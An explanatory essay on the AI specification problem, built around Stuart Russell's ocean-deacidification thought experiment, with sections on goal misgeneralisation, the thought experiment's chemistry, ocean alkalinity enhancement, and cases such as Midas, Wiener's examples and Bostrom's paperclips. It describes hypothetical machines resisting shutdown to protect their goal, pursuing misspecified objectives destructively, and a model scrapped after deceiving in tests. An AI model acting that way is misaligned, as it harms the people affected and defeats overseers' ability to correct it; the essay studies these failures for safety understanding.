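# The specification problem: the ocean-deacidification thought experiment and other wrongly specified objectives

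## Objectives and what it means to specify them correctly

The specification problem is the difficulty of giving a machine an objective that matches what people want closely enough for the machine to pursue it safely. It is mainly a problem in artificial intelligence (AI), but engineers and economists face versions of it too. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to remove the acid from the oceans, and it does so with a catalyst that uses up much of the oxygen in the air. This happens because the people who set the task didn't specify that the air must stay breathable, not because the machine malfunctioned.

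Stating the problem exactly requires a few terms, which a phone's route planner can illustrate. The planner is an agent, which is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions. (In AI the word does not imply acting on someone's behalf, as Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*; even a thermostat counts.) Its objective is the standard by which it chooses, such as the fewest minutes on the road. Optimising means searching the available options for the one that best meets that standard. When engineers write the standard as a number to keep low, they call it a cost or loss function. A reward function gives states or actions a score to keep high, and developers use it to train or direct an agent. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for somebody, taking everything into account. A ten-minute delay lowers utility slightly on holiday but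 a great deal on the way to a job interview.

The planner's specified objective is to minimise travel time. The intended objective is whatever the traveller wants, all things considered, which probably includes arriving soon but also not scraping the car on a farm track. Real route planners already have to deal with this difference. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a planner that learns part of its objective by inferring people's unstated route preferences from example journeys. This improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent at a global scale, which suggests that drivers care about more than travel time.

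### The standard model

People specify an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model of AI. The model rests on defining a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people should maximise expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli later proposed averaging utility instead of money. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is transitivity,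 which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

AI researchers of the 1940s and 1950s adopted this as their notion of what to build. It comes in several forms. A route planner receives a cost function and a test for having arrived, and it looks for the sequence of actions that passes the test with the lowest total cost. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the developers supply a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$.

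Other fields also optimise a function that somebody supplies from outside before the optimising starts. Control theorists minimise cost functions, operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. Chatbots are a less clear case, because nobody writes down a formula for a good answer. Developers typically train a reward model on human judgements of sample answers and use its scores as the reward. The chatbot is still trained to maximise a number produced by a method that people chose.

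Russell calls the standard model "a mistake". People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, so it makes sense to judge their intelligence by how well they do it. But a machine has only the objective that somebody gave it, and a more capable machine will achieve that objective more thoroughly whether or not it was the right one. Russell's objection holds only because people can seldom specify their objectives "completely and correctly" outside artificial settings such as a simulated Go board. Where they can, he accepts the standard model. His own proposal, in which the machine starts out unsure of the objective, includes it as a special case. His claim is therefore narrower than the word "mistake" suggests, and it depends on what "completely and correctly" means.

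### Complete is not the same as correct

In decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference ordering is complete when, for any two outcomes A and B, it ranks A at least as good as B or B at least as good as A. If both hold, it ranks them equally. This differs from the ordinary sense, in which a complete objective leaves out nothing important. An objective is correct when it ranks outcomes as people would.

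It is easy to make an objective complete in the technical sense, but hard to make it correct. Any function that gives every outcome a number ranks every pair of outcomes, because any two numbers can be compared. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes and runs past a primary school as the children come out, while another takes 21 minutes by the main road. A planner that scores each route by minus its minutes gives them −20 and −21, and picks the school route. But suppose the traveller would accept up to five extra minutes to avoid the children. Her own scores are −25 and −21, so she would take the main road. The planner's scoring rule is complete because it ranks both routes, but it is incorrect because its ranking differs from hers.

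An objective that omits something still ranks outcomes that differ in it. The planner has no term for schools, so it gives two routes that take equally long the same score even if only one passes a school, and it ranks the route past the school higher if that route is one second faster. Similarly, an objective that measures only the acidity of the sea scores a world with breathable air and a world without it as equal if their seas are equally acidic, and it ranks the world without breathable air higher if its sea is slightly less acidic.

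In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made this point about reward functions in general: one that covers a single aspect of a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) used a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the situation, $r(s) = \theta^T f(s)$, where $f$ lists the features and $\theta$ the weights. Leaving a feature out therefore has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. In one of their simulated rooms, Alice sent a robot to a purple door and forgot to mention a vase on the way. The specified reward had a positive weight on reaching the door and none on broken vases, and the robot that optimised it broke the vase.

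When Russell worries that people cannot specify objectives "completely", the omissions he has in mind make an objective incorrect rather than incomplete, in the technical sense. The distinction matters because a machine whose objective had real gaps might be built to stop and ask when it reached one. A numerical objective has no gaps, so nothing in it marks where a question would have been useful.

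People's preferences have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Being unable to compare the two is different from finding them exactly equal, and the standard test is to improve one option slightly. Adding ten dollars to one side would decide the matter for someone who was truly indifferent, but seems unlikely to do so for someone who couldn't compare them. Orthodox decision theory assumes that such gaps don't exist. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) examines them, using the example of people who have no preference, not even a weak one, over certain trades of apples for oranges.

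Gaps in people's preferences complicate the definition of "correct", because a function that assigns each outcome a single number ranks every pair of outcomes. At most, we can require that A gets a higher number than B whenever people prefer A to B. Where people have no ranking, the function will still supply one that nobody holds. A common alternative in decision theory is to use a set of utility functions and count A as better than B only when every function in the set agrees. This preserves the gaps but often gives no answer.

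A correct objective also has to rank risks. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 minutes four times out of five, but 60 minutes when the level crossing is shut, and the main road always takes 30. The shortcut averages 28 minutes, so a planner that minimises expected travel time chooses it. A traveller whose train leaves in 40 minutes may well prefer the main road. She and the planner both rank 20 minutes above 30 and 30 above 60 when the times are certain, but they differ on how much worse 60 is than 30. Russell therefore describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", which cover far more than a ranking of destinations and arrival times.

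A score can also fail because it leaves out context. Cutting through the hospital's ambulance bay is wrong on an ordinary trip but may be right with a badly injured passenger. If the planner scores routes only by time and distance, and these are the same on both trips, any fixed weighting of the two ranks the routes the same way both times and so gets one trip wrong. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) presents a general version of this argument for cases where a constraint applies in one context but not in another. A single score can still work if it includes the missing variable, here the injured passenger. But it is hard to know beforehand which variables to include, and adjusting the weights doesn't help with that.

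### Failures that are not specification failures

A machine can also do harm when its specified objective is exactly what somebody intended. A route planner with a flawless objective but last year's map may send a car to a bridge that the river has since washed away, because its belief about the world is false. Amodei and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure by imagining the system with perfect knowledge. If the objective is correct, the harm from false beliefs then disappears, whereas harm from a wrong objective persists "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

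The distinction affects which remedies work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define a mistake as harm that the system did not know its output would cause. They regard greater capability as a large part of the remedy. They also think it fairly implausible that a mistake alone would do severe harm, except in military uses and in research into new technologies, where a system might, for example, fail to foresee the destructive properties of a new compound. The last case is close to that of the ocean catalyst. But if a machine overlooks the loss of oxygen, better chemistry will help only if its objective gives some weight to oxygen, because otherwise the machine will foresee the loss and go ahead anyway.

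In cases of misuse, the system does what its user intends, but the user intends harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. The developer did not intend the attack, so whether an objective is "correct" depends on whose intentions are the measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that progress on misalignment can worsen misuse, because a system that reliably serves its users' goals is also more useful to users with terrible goals. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though some approaches could in principle avoid the trade-off.

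Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on a correct signal learns a different goal, is the failure easiest to confuse with a bad specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each right sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it often had an expert bot as a partner, which visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too. It still steered well around obstacles, but it collected repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its rewards.

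The reward was correct, but in training the agent earned as much by following its partner as by visiting the spheres in order. The agent then pursued the wrong goal competently. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, an ordinary breakdown that is much less harmful than skilful pursuit of the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they actually use, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. The specification problem is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralisation is a mismatch between the design objective and the system's behaviour.

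Wrong specification and misgeneralisation can both happen in one system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. They are easy to confuse because that paper attributes wrong objectives often to "under-specification", the word Shah and colleagues use for the cause of misgeneralisation. The remedies differ, however. In one video game, an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level instead, and more varied training prevented the failure. Varied training would not have helped if the reward had been for reaching the end of the level. Better knowledge of the world fixes neither problem and can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that a system with a wrong goal pursues it more competently when it plans with a more accurate model of the world.

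Outside a laboratory, it can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from misgeneralisation or a wrong specification. OpenAI fine-tuned the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed tips when asked about stealing from a grocery store. This may have been misgeneralisation, if its training contained few harmful questions and it learned to be informative regardless. But the people rating its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. If they preferred answers like this one, the specification was wrong, because the reward encouraged such answers. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

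## The ocean thought experiment

In the World Economic Forum interview *What is AI?* (2022), Russell imagines people asking a machine to fix the acidification of the oceans. The machine finds a catalytic reaction that does this very efficiently. But the reaction "consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere", and everyone dies unpleasantly over several hours.

Russell considers the natural reply that people should state the objective more carefully. If they tell the machine not to forget the oxygen, its next reaction poisons all the fish. If they tell it not to kill the fish either, they then have to think of the seaweed, and the list continues, in his words, "on and on and on".

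Each condition removes some plans and leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. Once a condition protects the oxygen, the machine chooses the remaining plan that best reduces acidity. That plan may poison the fish, because the objective still has no term for them.

Suppose the delegates at a climate conference make the request and, to prevent such problems, insist that all by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The first condition rules out a reaction that leaves mercury in the water, but not one that uses up the oxygen people need, because missing oxygen isn't a by-product. The second probably rules out more than the delegates have in mind. Fish breathe the oxygen in the water, so a reaction in the sea that used up the air's oxygen would suffocate them well before it affected anyone on land. A machine that foresaw this would have to drop the plan, even though nobody had mentioned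 the air. It could still dig up inhabited towns to get the limestone beneath them, because doing so wouldn't harm any fish.

The condition on fish, taken strictly, also rules out almost every useful plan, because any ship that spreads lime will kill a few fish with its propeller. The delegates would have to decide how many deaths of each species they would accept for a given drop in acidity.

Even the word "deacidify" is ambiguous. On the pH scale, 7 is neutral, lower numbers are acidic and higher numbers are alkaline. The surface ocean has an average pH of 8.04, according to Knowable Magazine, so it is already alkaline. Acidification means that its pH has fallen, by about 0.1 since the start of the industrial age, which corresponds to about a quarter more hydrogen ions. If the delegates ask for the old pH back, the machine has a point at which to stop, but if they ask for as little acid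 as possible, it scores best by making the sea as caustic as drain cleaner.

### The four premises

In *If We Succeed*, Russell names two things that would together "assure catastrophe": a highly competent machine, and people who cannot specify human preferences completely and correctly. The words "highly competent" cover several assumptions. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The machine pursues the stated objective and nothing else.
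2. Even a careful statement of the objective omits something people need.
3. Some plan that sacrifices the omitted thing scores at least as well as every harmless plan.
4. Nobody stops the plan in time.

If all four hold, the machine may destroy something people need. The harm isn't certain, because a harmful plan and a harmless one could tie for the best score, and the machine could then choose either. But if the harmful plan scores strictly higher, an optimising machine that knows about it will choose it.

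People routinely violate the premise about pursuing nothing else. In GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, a transcript of a shorter cut of the interview, Russell imagines sending someone for coffee in an expensive Paris hotel. If a cup costs 13 euros, the person may well come back and ask whether to go next door. A house painter asks before taking down the drainpipes. Russell explains that people can do this because they often know that they don't know everything others care about. In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, a podcast transcript, he makes a similar point about taxis. A passenger who asks for the airport has not stated a complete objective, since the driver could meet it by mowing down pedestrians. The request works because driver and passenger share a great deal of understanding about what else matters.

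If the machine treated its instructions as the taxi driver treats his, the conference could make its request in one sentence and the machine would discard the catalyst. The request would still leave out just as much, but this would do no harm. Russell's claim that AI systems lack this ability fits a planner with a fixed formula better than today's chatbots, which often ask before they act. However, a system can understand a wish without giving it any weight.

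The premise that training produces a system that satisfies its objective can also be false without making anyone safer. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that three kinds of error guarantee systematic deviations from the objective, however good the specification. Approximation error arises when no setting of the model matches the ideal behaviour, estimation error when the training data are only a sample, and optimisation error when training stops short of the best setting. A machine trained to reduce acidity might therefore pursue something slightly different, and whether people could still breathe would depend on what that was.

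People could avoid the catastrophe by including everything important in the objective, but they would also have to give the oxygen enough weight. Suppose the objective is to restore the old pH quickly, and the machine deducts one point for each year a plan takes. Spreading lime takes 80 years and scores −80, while the catalyst takes one year and scores −1. The delegates then deduct $w$ points for each per cent of the atmosphere's oxygen that a plan uses up. The catalyst uses up 25 per cent, so it now scores $-1 - 25w$, which is still higher than −80 if $w$ is less than about 3.2. With a weight of 3, for example, the catalyst scores −76, so the machine still chooses it and uses up the oxygen.

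Russell doubts that further prohibitions would help. In the Aventine interview he compares them to tax law, which governments have been writing for 6,000 years. Well-paid lawyers keep finding ways around it because their clients don't want to pay. The comparison is fair in one respect, since a machine whose best plan is prohibited will choose the next best, which the rules may only just permit. But unlike a tax avoider, who gains by not paying, the machine gains nothing from the loss of oxygen itself, so it will use a gap in the rules only if that improves its score.

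For this reason, an omission does no harm when the best plan doesn't affect what was omitted. If spreading lime restored the pH faster than any catalyst could, the machine would spread lime and people could still breathe, even though the objective was just as badly stated. Whether a harmful plan ranks highest depends on the chemistry of the sea and on which plans the machine can find. A more capable machine can find more harmful plans, but also more harmless ones. The wording of the objective alone therefore cannot show that the premise is true.

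Even if people noticed the problem, they might be unable to intervene. Russell argues that a machine certain of its objective would count being switched off as a failure, because it could then achieve little. He expects such machines to take steps in advance to protect the objective. A machine that did let people switch it off might already have released something they couldn't recall. For example, a catalyst that copied itself and doubled in quantity every day would grow from one kilogram to about a million tonnes in 30 days, and half of that would appear on the last day. Switching off the machine on day 29 would not stop the catalyst from doubling again.

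### The oxygen and carbon arithmetic

The loss of a quarter of the air's oxygen in Russell's story is too small to cause the ending he gives it. Air at sea level is about 21 per cent oxygen and has a normal pressure of one atmosphere, so its oxygen pressure is about 0.21 atmospheres. How easily oxygen enters the blood depends on this pressure. Losing a quarter of the oxygen would lower it to about 0.157 atmospheres, the same as at roughly 2,400 metres now. In Mexico City, at 2,240 metres, it is about 0.16 atmospheres. Visitors may get headaches and run out of breath on the stairs, but more than 20 million people live in and around the city. Most of the world's population lives much lower down and would not suffocate.

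People in the mountains would fare much worse. The air in Mexico City would hold as little oxygen as air at about 4,500 metres does now. The air in La Paz, Bolivia, at about 3,600 metres, would be like today's air at 5,800 metres, which is higher than any permanent town. Some people with heart or lung disease would die even at sea level.

Killing nearly everyone would take a much larger loss of oxygen. If half the oxygen disappeared, breathing at sea level would be like breathing at an altitude of about 5,500 metres. If two-thirds disappeared, the oxygen pressure at sea level would fall to about 0.07 atmospheres, as on the summit of Everest, where people who haven't spent weeks adapting lose consciousness within minutes.

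The quantities do not match the task either. The atmosphere contains about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ moles of oxygen (a mole is about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules), and a quarter of that is $9.3 \times 10^{18}$. The oceans have absorbed about 175 billion tonnes of carbon since 1850. Carbon weighs 12 grams per mole, so this comes to $1.46 \times 10^{16}$ moles, and

$$\frac{9.3 \times 10^{18}}{1.46 \times 10^{16}} \approx 640.$$

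The reaction would use more than 600 molecules of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide that had entered the sea.

Removing the acid doesn't require any oxygen. The carbon in carbon dioxide has already combined with as much oxygen as it can hold, so more oxygen would not destroy it. Oxygen and acid do disappear together when a metal such as magnesium corrodes:

$$\mathrm{2Mg + O_2 + 4H^+ \rightarrow 2Mg^{2+} + 2H_2O}$$

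Each molecule of oxygen removes four hydrogen ions. If roughly one hydrogen ion must be removed for each molecule of carbon dioxide, this route would need only about a ten-thousandth of the atmosphere's oxygen. It would also need well over 100 billion tonnes of magnesium metal, which no catalyst can supply.

A further difficulty is that oxygen enters the sea slowly. Each day, wind and waves drive enough gas exchange to replace the oxygen in about the top four metres of water, or roughly one mole per square metre. Even if the reaction used up every molecule that entered, the sea would need about 70 years to take in a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. A faster loss would require a reaction in the air or in the thin film at the water's surface. Laboratories that track atmospheric oxygen can detect changes of a few parts per million, so they would notice the loss within days, and people would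 then have decades to respond.

These corrections make it unlikely that a lethal plan would be the best way to deacidify the sea, or that nobody could stop it. But the objective still gives oxygen no weight, so using 600 molecules where none is needed is wasteful but doesn't lower the plan's score. The general argument requires that the objective omits something important, not necessarily oxygen, and that sacrificing it improves the score. The story illustrates how this could happen but provides no evidence that it would.

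A different request makes the chemistry more plausible. Nitrogen and oxygen from the air can combine with water to form dilute nitric acid, and the reaction needs no net input of energy:

$$\mathrm{2N_2 + 5O_2 + 2H_2O \rightarrow 4HNO_3}$$

In practice the reaction is far too slow to notice, and chemists know of no catalyst that would make it fast. A machine asked to deacidify the oceans would avoid such a catalyst, because it would make them more acidic. But a machine told to supply nitrate fertiliser as cheaply as possible might look for one. If the catalyst escaped into the sea and used up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen, it would leave the water about as acidic as vinegar. Oxygen enters the sea slowly enough that people would have time to notice, but they might have no way to remove the catalyst.

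### How people deacidify seawater

Carbon dioxide makes the sea more acidic because it reacts with water and releases hydrogen ions. The remedy is to add alkalinity, which the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Ocean alkalinity* defines as the water's ability to neutralise acid. This happens naturally when rain containing carbon dioxide dissolves alkaline rock and rivers carry the products to the sea, but it takes tens of thousands of years.

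Chalky material on the sea floor also neutralises acid as it dissolves. This reaction has a natural catalyst, as USC Dornsife's *Team cracks secrets of undersea chemical reaction that may reduce atmospheric CO2* explains. The slow step is making and breaking the bonds between carbon and oxygen, and an enzyme called carbonic anhydrase speeds it up. The reaction uses calcium carbonate, carbon dioxide and water:

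$$\mathrm{CaCO_3 + CO_2 + H_2O \rightarrow Ca^{2+} + 2HCO_3^-}$$

It takes no oxygen from the air. A catalyst that helps to deacidify the ocean therefore exists, without the side effect in Russell's story.

Some researchers propose speeding up the process by adding finely ground alkaline minerals or sodium hydroxide (lye) to the sea, which they call ocean alkalinity enhancement. McMaster University's *New electrochemical technology could de-acidify the oceans* argues that careful and continual treatment could reduce both the acidity of the sea and the carbon dioxide in the air. The treatment can do both to some extent, but the same dose of alkali cannot do both fully.

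A rough calculation for typical surface water shows why. Adding 100 micromoles of hydroxide to each kilogram of water at pH 8.04 raises the pH to about 8.2. The hydroxide converts some of the dissolved carbon dioxide into bicarbonate ($\mathrm{CO_2 + OH^- \rightarrow HCO_3^-}$), so the water can absorb more from the air. If the water stays at the surface long enough, it absorbs about 80 micromoles of carbon dioxide per kilogram. This carbon dioxide forms acid as it dissolves, and the pH falls back to about 8.06. The treatment has then stored a useful amount of carbon but lost about nine-tenths of its initial effect on pH. Mongabay's *Re-carbonizing the sea* (2023) accordingly describes the relief from acidification as temporary.

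The best treatment therefore depends on which objective people choose. To store carbon, they should keep the treated water at the surface, where it can absorb carbon dioxide. To protect a coral reef from acid, they would want the water to absorb as little of the gas as possible, or they would have to keep adding alkali. A machine that optimised for "deacidify the oceans" could do poorly on "use the oceans to remove carbon dioxide", or the reverse, even though the two sound like the same project.

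Storing carbon at a large enough scale would also reduce carbon dioxide in the air, which would make the surface water less acidic, but the whole ocean would recover slowly. Even if people removed huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, the effects of past emissions on the oceans would probably last for centuries, according to MIT Technology Review's *Don't Count on Geoengineering the Oceans* (2015).

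Field trials have so far been small. In 2014 the marine scientist Rebecca Albright and her team mixed sodium hydroxide and a dye into 270 tonnes of seawater and poured it over a reef in the southern Great Barrier Reef. The corals built their skeletons faster, as Hakai Magazine recounts. Albright thinks the method could work in a small bay, but that only cutting carbon emissions would fix ocean acidification in the long term.

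Saving Seafood reports that in a more recent trial in the Gulf of Maine, scientists pumped about 16,200 gallons (61,000 litres) of sodium hydroxide solution into the sea, with a red dye to help track it. Even at the strength of concentrated commercial lye, about 50 per cent by weight, that volume would contain only about 47 tonnes of sodium hydroxide. Neutralising the acid from all the carbon the oceans have absorbed since 1850 would take roughly 580 billion tonnes, or more than ten billion such trials. Nobody yet knows a quick, cheap way to restore the oceans, so a machine that could do it might have to use a process nobody had studied.

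The effect on marine life is the most prominent open question about alkalinity enhancement. The corals in Albright's trial benefited, but a treatment that helps one species may harm another. The University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that its researchers tested two groups of plankton near the base of the food chain, diatoms, which build shells of silica, and coccolithophores, which cover themselves in chalky plates. Both tolerated some forms of treatment. That is encouraging but doesn't show what would happen at scale, because alkaline minerals differ in what else they release. One that releases silica, for example, might favour diatoms over their competitors. Science's *An Alkaline Solution* (2023) describes continuing doubts about the environmental side effects and the amount of carbon the method would capture.

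Researchers are also testing whether the added alkali harms lobsters and other crustaceans. Pulitzer Center's *Lobsters and Acidic Seas* (2026) explains that lobsters are difficult to study because they dislike warm seawater and eat each other. The researchers don't have to assume that their list of species to check is complete, because a small trial limits the damage if the list omits something, and people can stop before the next trial. That protection depends on continued monitoring, and in August 2026 a halt to United States government funding threatened to end the research on crustaceans.

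## King Midas, paperclips and other imagined cases

Stories in which people get exactly what they ask for and regret it are much older than computers. Writers on AI have borrowed several of them and made up others, including the ocean case. The objectives in these stories fail because they omit something people need, use a poor stand-in for what people want, or have no stopping point. Sometimes people try to repair the objectives one loophole at a time.

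### King Midas

In the Greek myth, a god grants Midas his wish that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and wine turn to gold. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's nineteenth-century retelling, his daughter does as well. Midas wants gold for the good life he expects it to bring, but his wish makes no exception for anything he needs.

King Midas said exactly what he meant, so clearer wording would not have saved him. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial intelligence King Midas problem* describes him as someone who "thought he wanted as much gold as possible". He was mistaken about his own wants, and a machine that had read his mind at that moment would have found the same wish.

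The myth is a poor model of a machine in one respect, because nothing in it makes plans. The gift turns whatever Midas touches to gold, and the golden bread isn't a means to anything. A machine told to produce as much gold as possible by his touch would have a reason to keep him fed. In Ovid's version the god also takes the gift back when Midas begs him to, so the harm can be undone.

Russell still uses the comparison. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he raised the "King Midas problem" at the summit in February and blamed "a combination of misalignment and competence". He returned to it in October in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, after OpenAI scrapped a model that had behaved deceptively in tests. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо*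 (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, says Russell thinks the standard model worked well in laboratories because the machines there could do so little. If a robot can only roll around the building, people can foresee most of what will follow from "go to the lift", but they can't do that for a system with many more abilities that acts in the outside world.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh also discusses Midas in his 2026 book *God AI*. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026) introduces an extract from the book and describes the danger as a poorly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI. This differs slightly from Russell's problem, because developers train a chatbot towards some objective before anyone types a prompt, and a careless prompt does harm only if that training has left the chatbot likely to take it literally.

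### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early warning about computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common view that people will always control a machine because they made it. Programs that learned to play draughts (checkers) could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Machines also work so fast that people may not understand what one is doing until long after it has finished.

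Wiener compared the operators of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles may be sound, but he can't stand because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, an off switch is useless to operators who don't know they should press it. Russell expects a machine to resist being switched off, but Wiener's machine need not resist if it finishes before anyone notices a problem.

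Wiener's first illustration is the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in the library, he might have drowned before he found it. The industrial equivalent is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Both objectives lack a stopping point. The factory's objective also uses bottles as a stand-in for profit, which works only while customers are buying them.

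Wiener's most serious example is a machine that learns when to launch a nuclear war. It would have to learn from a war game, because real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity before the machine had enough experience. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win "on points" even if the country does not survive. A stopping point would not help, because the scoring rules would still be wrong.

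He also retells W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man uses a magic paw to wish for £200. Machinery at the factory then kills his son, and the company pays the family £200 in consolation. The man didn't specify how the money should arrive. But in Jacobs's story a holy man has put a spell on the paw to teach people not to interfere with fate, so the harm is intended. A machine told only to obtain £200 would have no reason to choose a fatal accident over a harmless way of getting the money.

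Wiener's conclusion, which doesn't depend on magic, is that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The condition matters because a factory owner who counts his stock every Friday can give the machine a bad objective and lose only a week's bottles.

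### Paperclips and perverse instantiation

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first mentions paperclips to show that such a machine need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he imagines a well-meaning team making a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

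In many retellings of the paperclip story, the mistake is in an order. In *AI*, Scialabba's (2026) review of Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, people command a machine to maximise paperclip production. In Bostrom's version, the designers have built the wrong goal into the machine, so wording later orders more carefully would not remove it.

The paperclip objective includes only paperclips and has no stopping point. Adding a limit would make it much less dangerous, but perhaps not safe. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it can always raise its chance of success a little by building more equipment to check.

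Bostrom also argues that a machine with a clear top goal would protect that goal, because changing it would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. This applies to a paperclip maximiser as much as to a friendly machine. He suggests asking a superintelligence to work out what people mean by a request, which would make careless wording less dangerous. But he still considers the choice of top goal "of the utmost importance", since the machine would help only if its goal gave it a reason to.

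A less obvious failure described in the same paper is the "false utopia", a world that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Unlike Midas, who discovered his mistake when he tried to eat, people in a false utopia might see nothing wrong.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviews Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which introduces the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine meeting the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In Bostrom's example, people ask a machine to make them smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. When they forbid it to interfere with those muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. They then ask it to make them happy instead, and it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres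 of their brains.

A smile is a bad stand-in for happiness because it indicates happiness only when happiness causes it. Forbidding one cause of false smiles leaves the others available. Asking for happiness itself is better, but if the machine measures happiness by pleasure, the objective still omits whatever else people want, such as friends who exist.

### Russell's climate system

Wells's *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* recounts a similar case, which Russell described on BBC Radio 4 before he told the ocean story. People ask a very intelligent system to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration, and it works out that the easiest way is to get rid of all humans. If they forbid it to kill anyone, it persuades them to have fewer children until nobody is left.

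This objective has a definite stopping point, at about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with more than 420 now, but it includes no term for people. The ban on killing fails because it forbids only one method, when people want humanity to survive. Banning persuasion too would be awkward, since governments already run campaigns for smaller families, which few people regard as an attack.

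The climate case is more plausible than the ocean case in one way. Removing people would help the machine reach its target, because people cause the emissions, whereas using up the oxygen does nothing to deacidify the sea. Removing people would not be enough, however, because about 15 to 40 per cent of the carbon dioxide they emit stays in the air for more than a thousand years. To reach the target sooner, the machine would have to take carbon dioxide out of the air, and if it could do that quickly, it would gain less from removing people. Persuasion would be slower still, because the last generation would go on driving and heating their homes for most of a century.

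| Case | Stated objective | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Midas | Turn everything he touches to gold | Gold stands in for a good life; no exception for food or family |
| Bottle factory | Maximum productivity | Bottles stand in for profit; no stopping point |
| War machine | Win the war game | Points stand in for the national interest |
| Paperclips | As many paperclips as possible | Omits everything else; no stopping point |
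| Smiles | Make people smile | Smiles stand in for happiness; each patch leaves another loophole |
| Climate system | Return carbon dioxide to its old level | Omits people; the patch bans killing but not persuasion |
| Oceans | Deacidify the oceans | Omits oxygen, then fish, then seaweed; may lack a stopping point |

### What an imagined case can establish

A single counterexample refutes a general claim, even if the example is odd. If a paperclip maximiser is possible, it refutes both the claim that a machine is safe if it does exactly what people tell it to and the claim that a machine must hate people in order to destroy them. The example only has to be possible, so it doesn't matter that, as *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains, nobody is likely to build a machine with that goal. The paper adds that paperclips carry little of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning wars. That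 makes them a reasonable choice, because the disaster can't be blamed on a sinister goal.

An imagined case can also show how a failure would unfold, and so where people could interrupt it. The bottle factory needs a limit on production or an owner who checks the warehouse, while the war machine needs different rules for winning.

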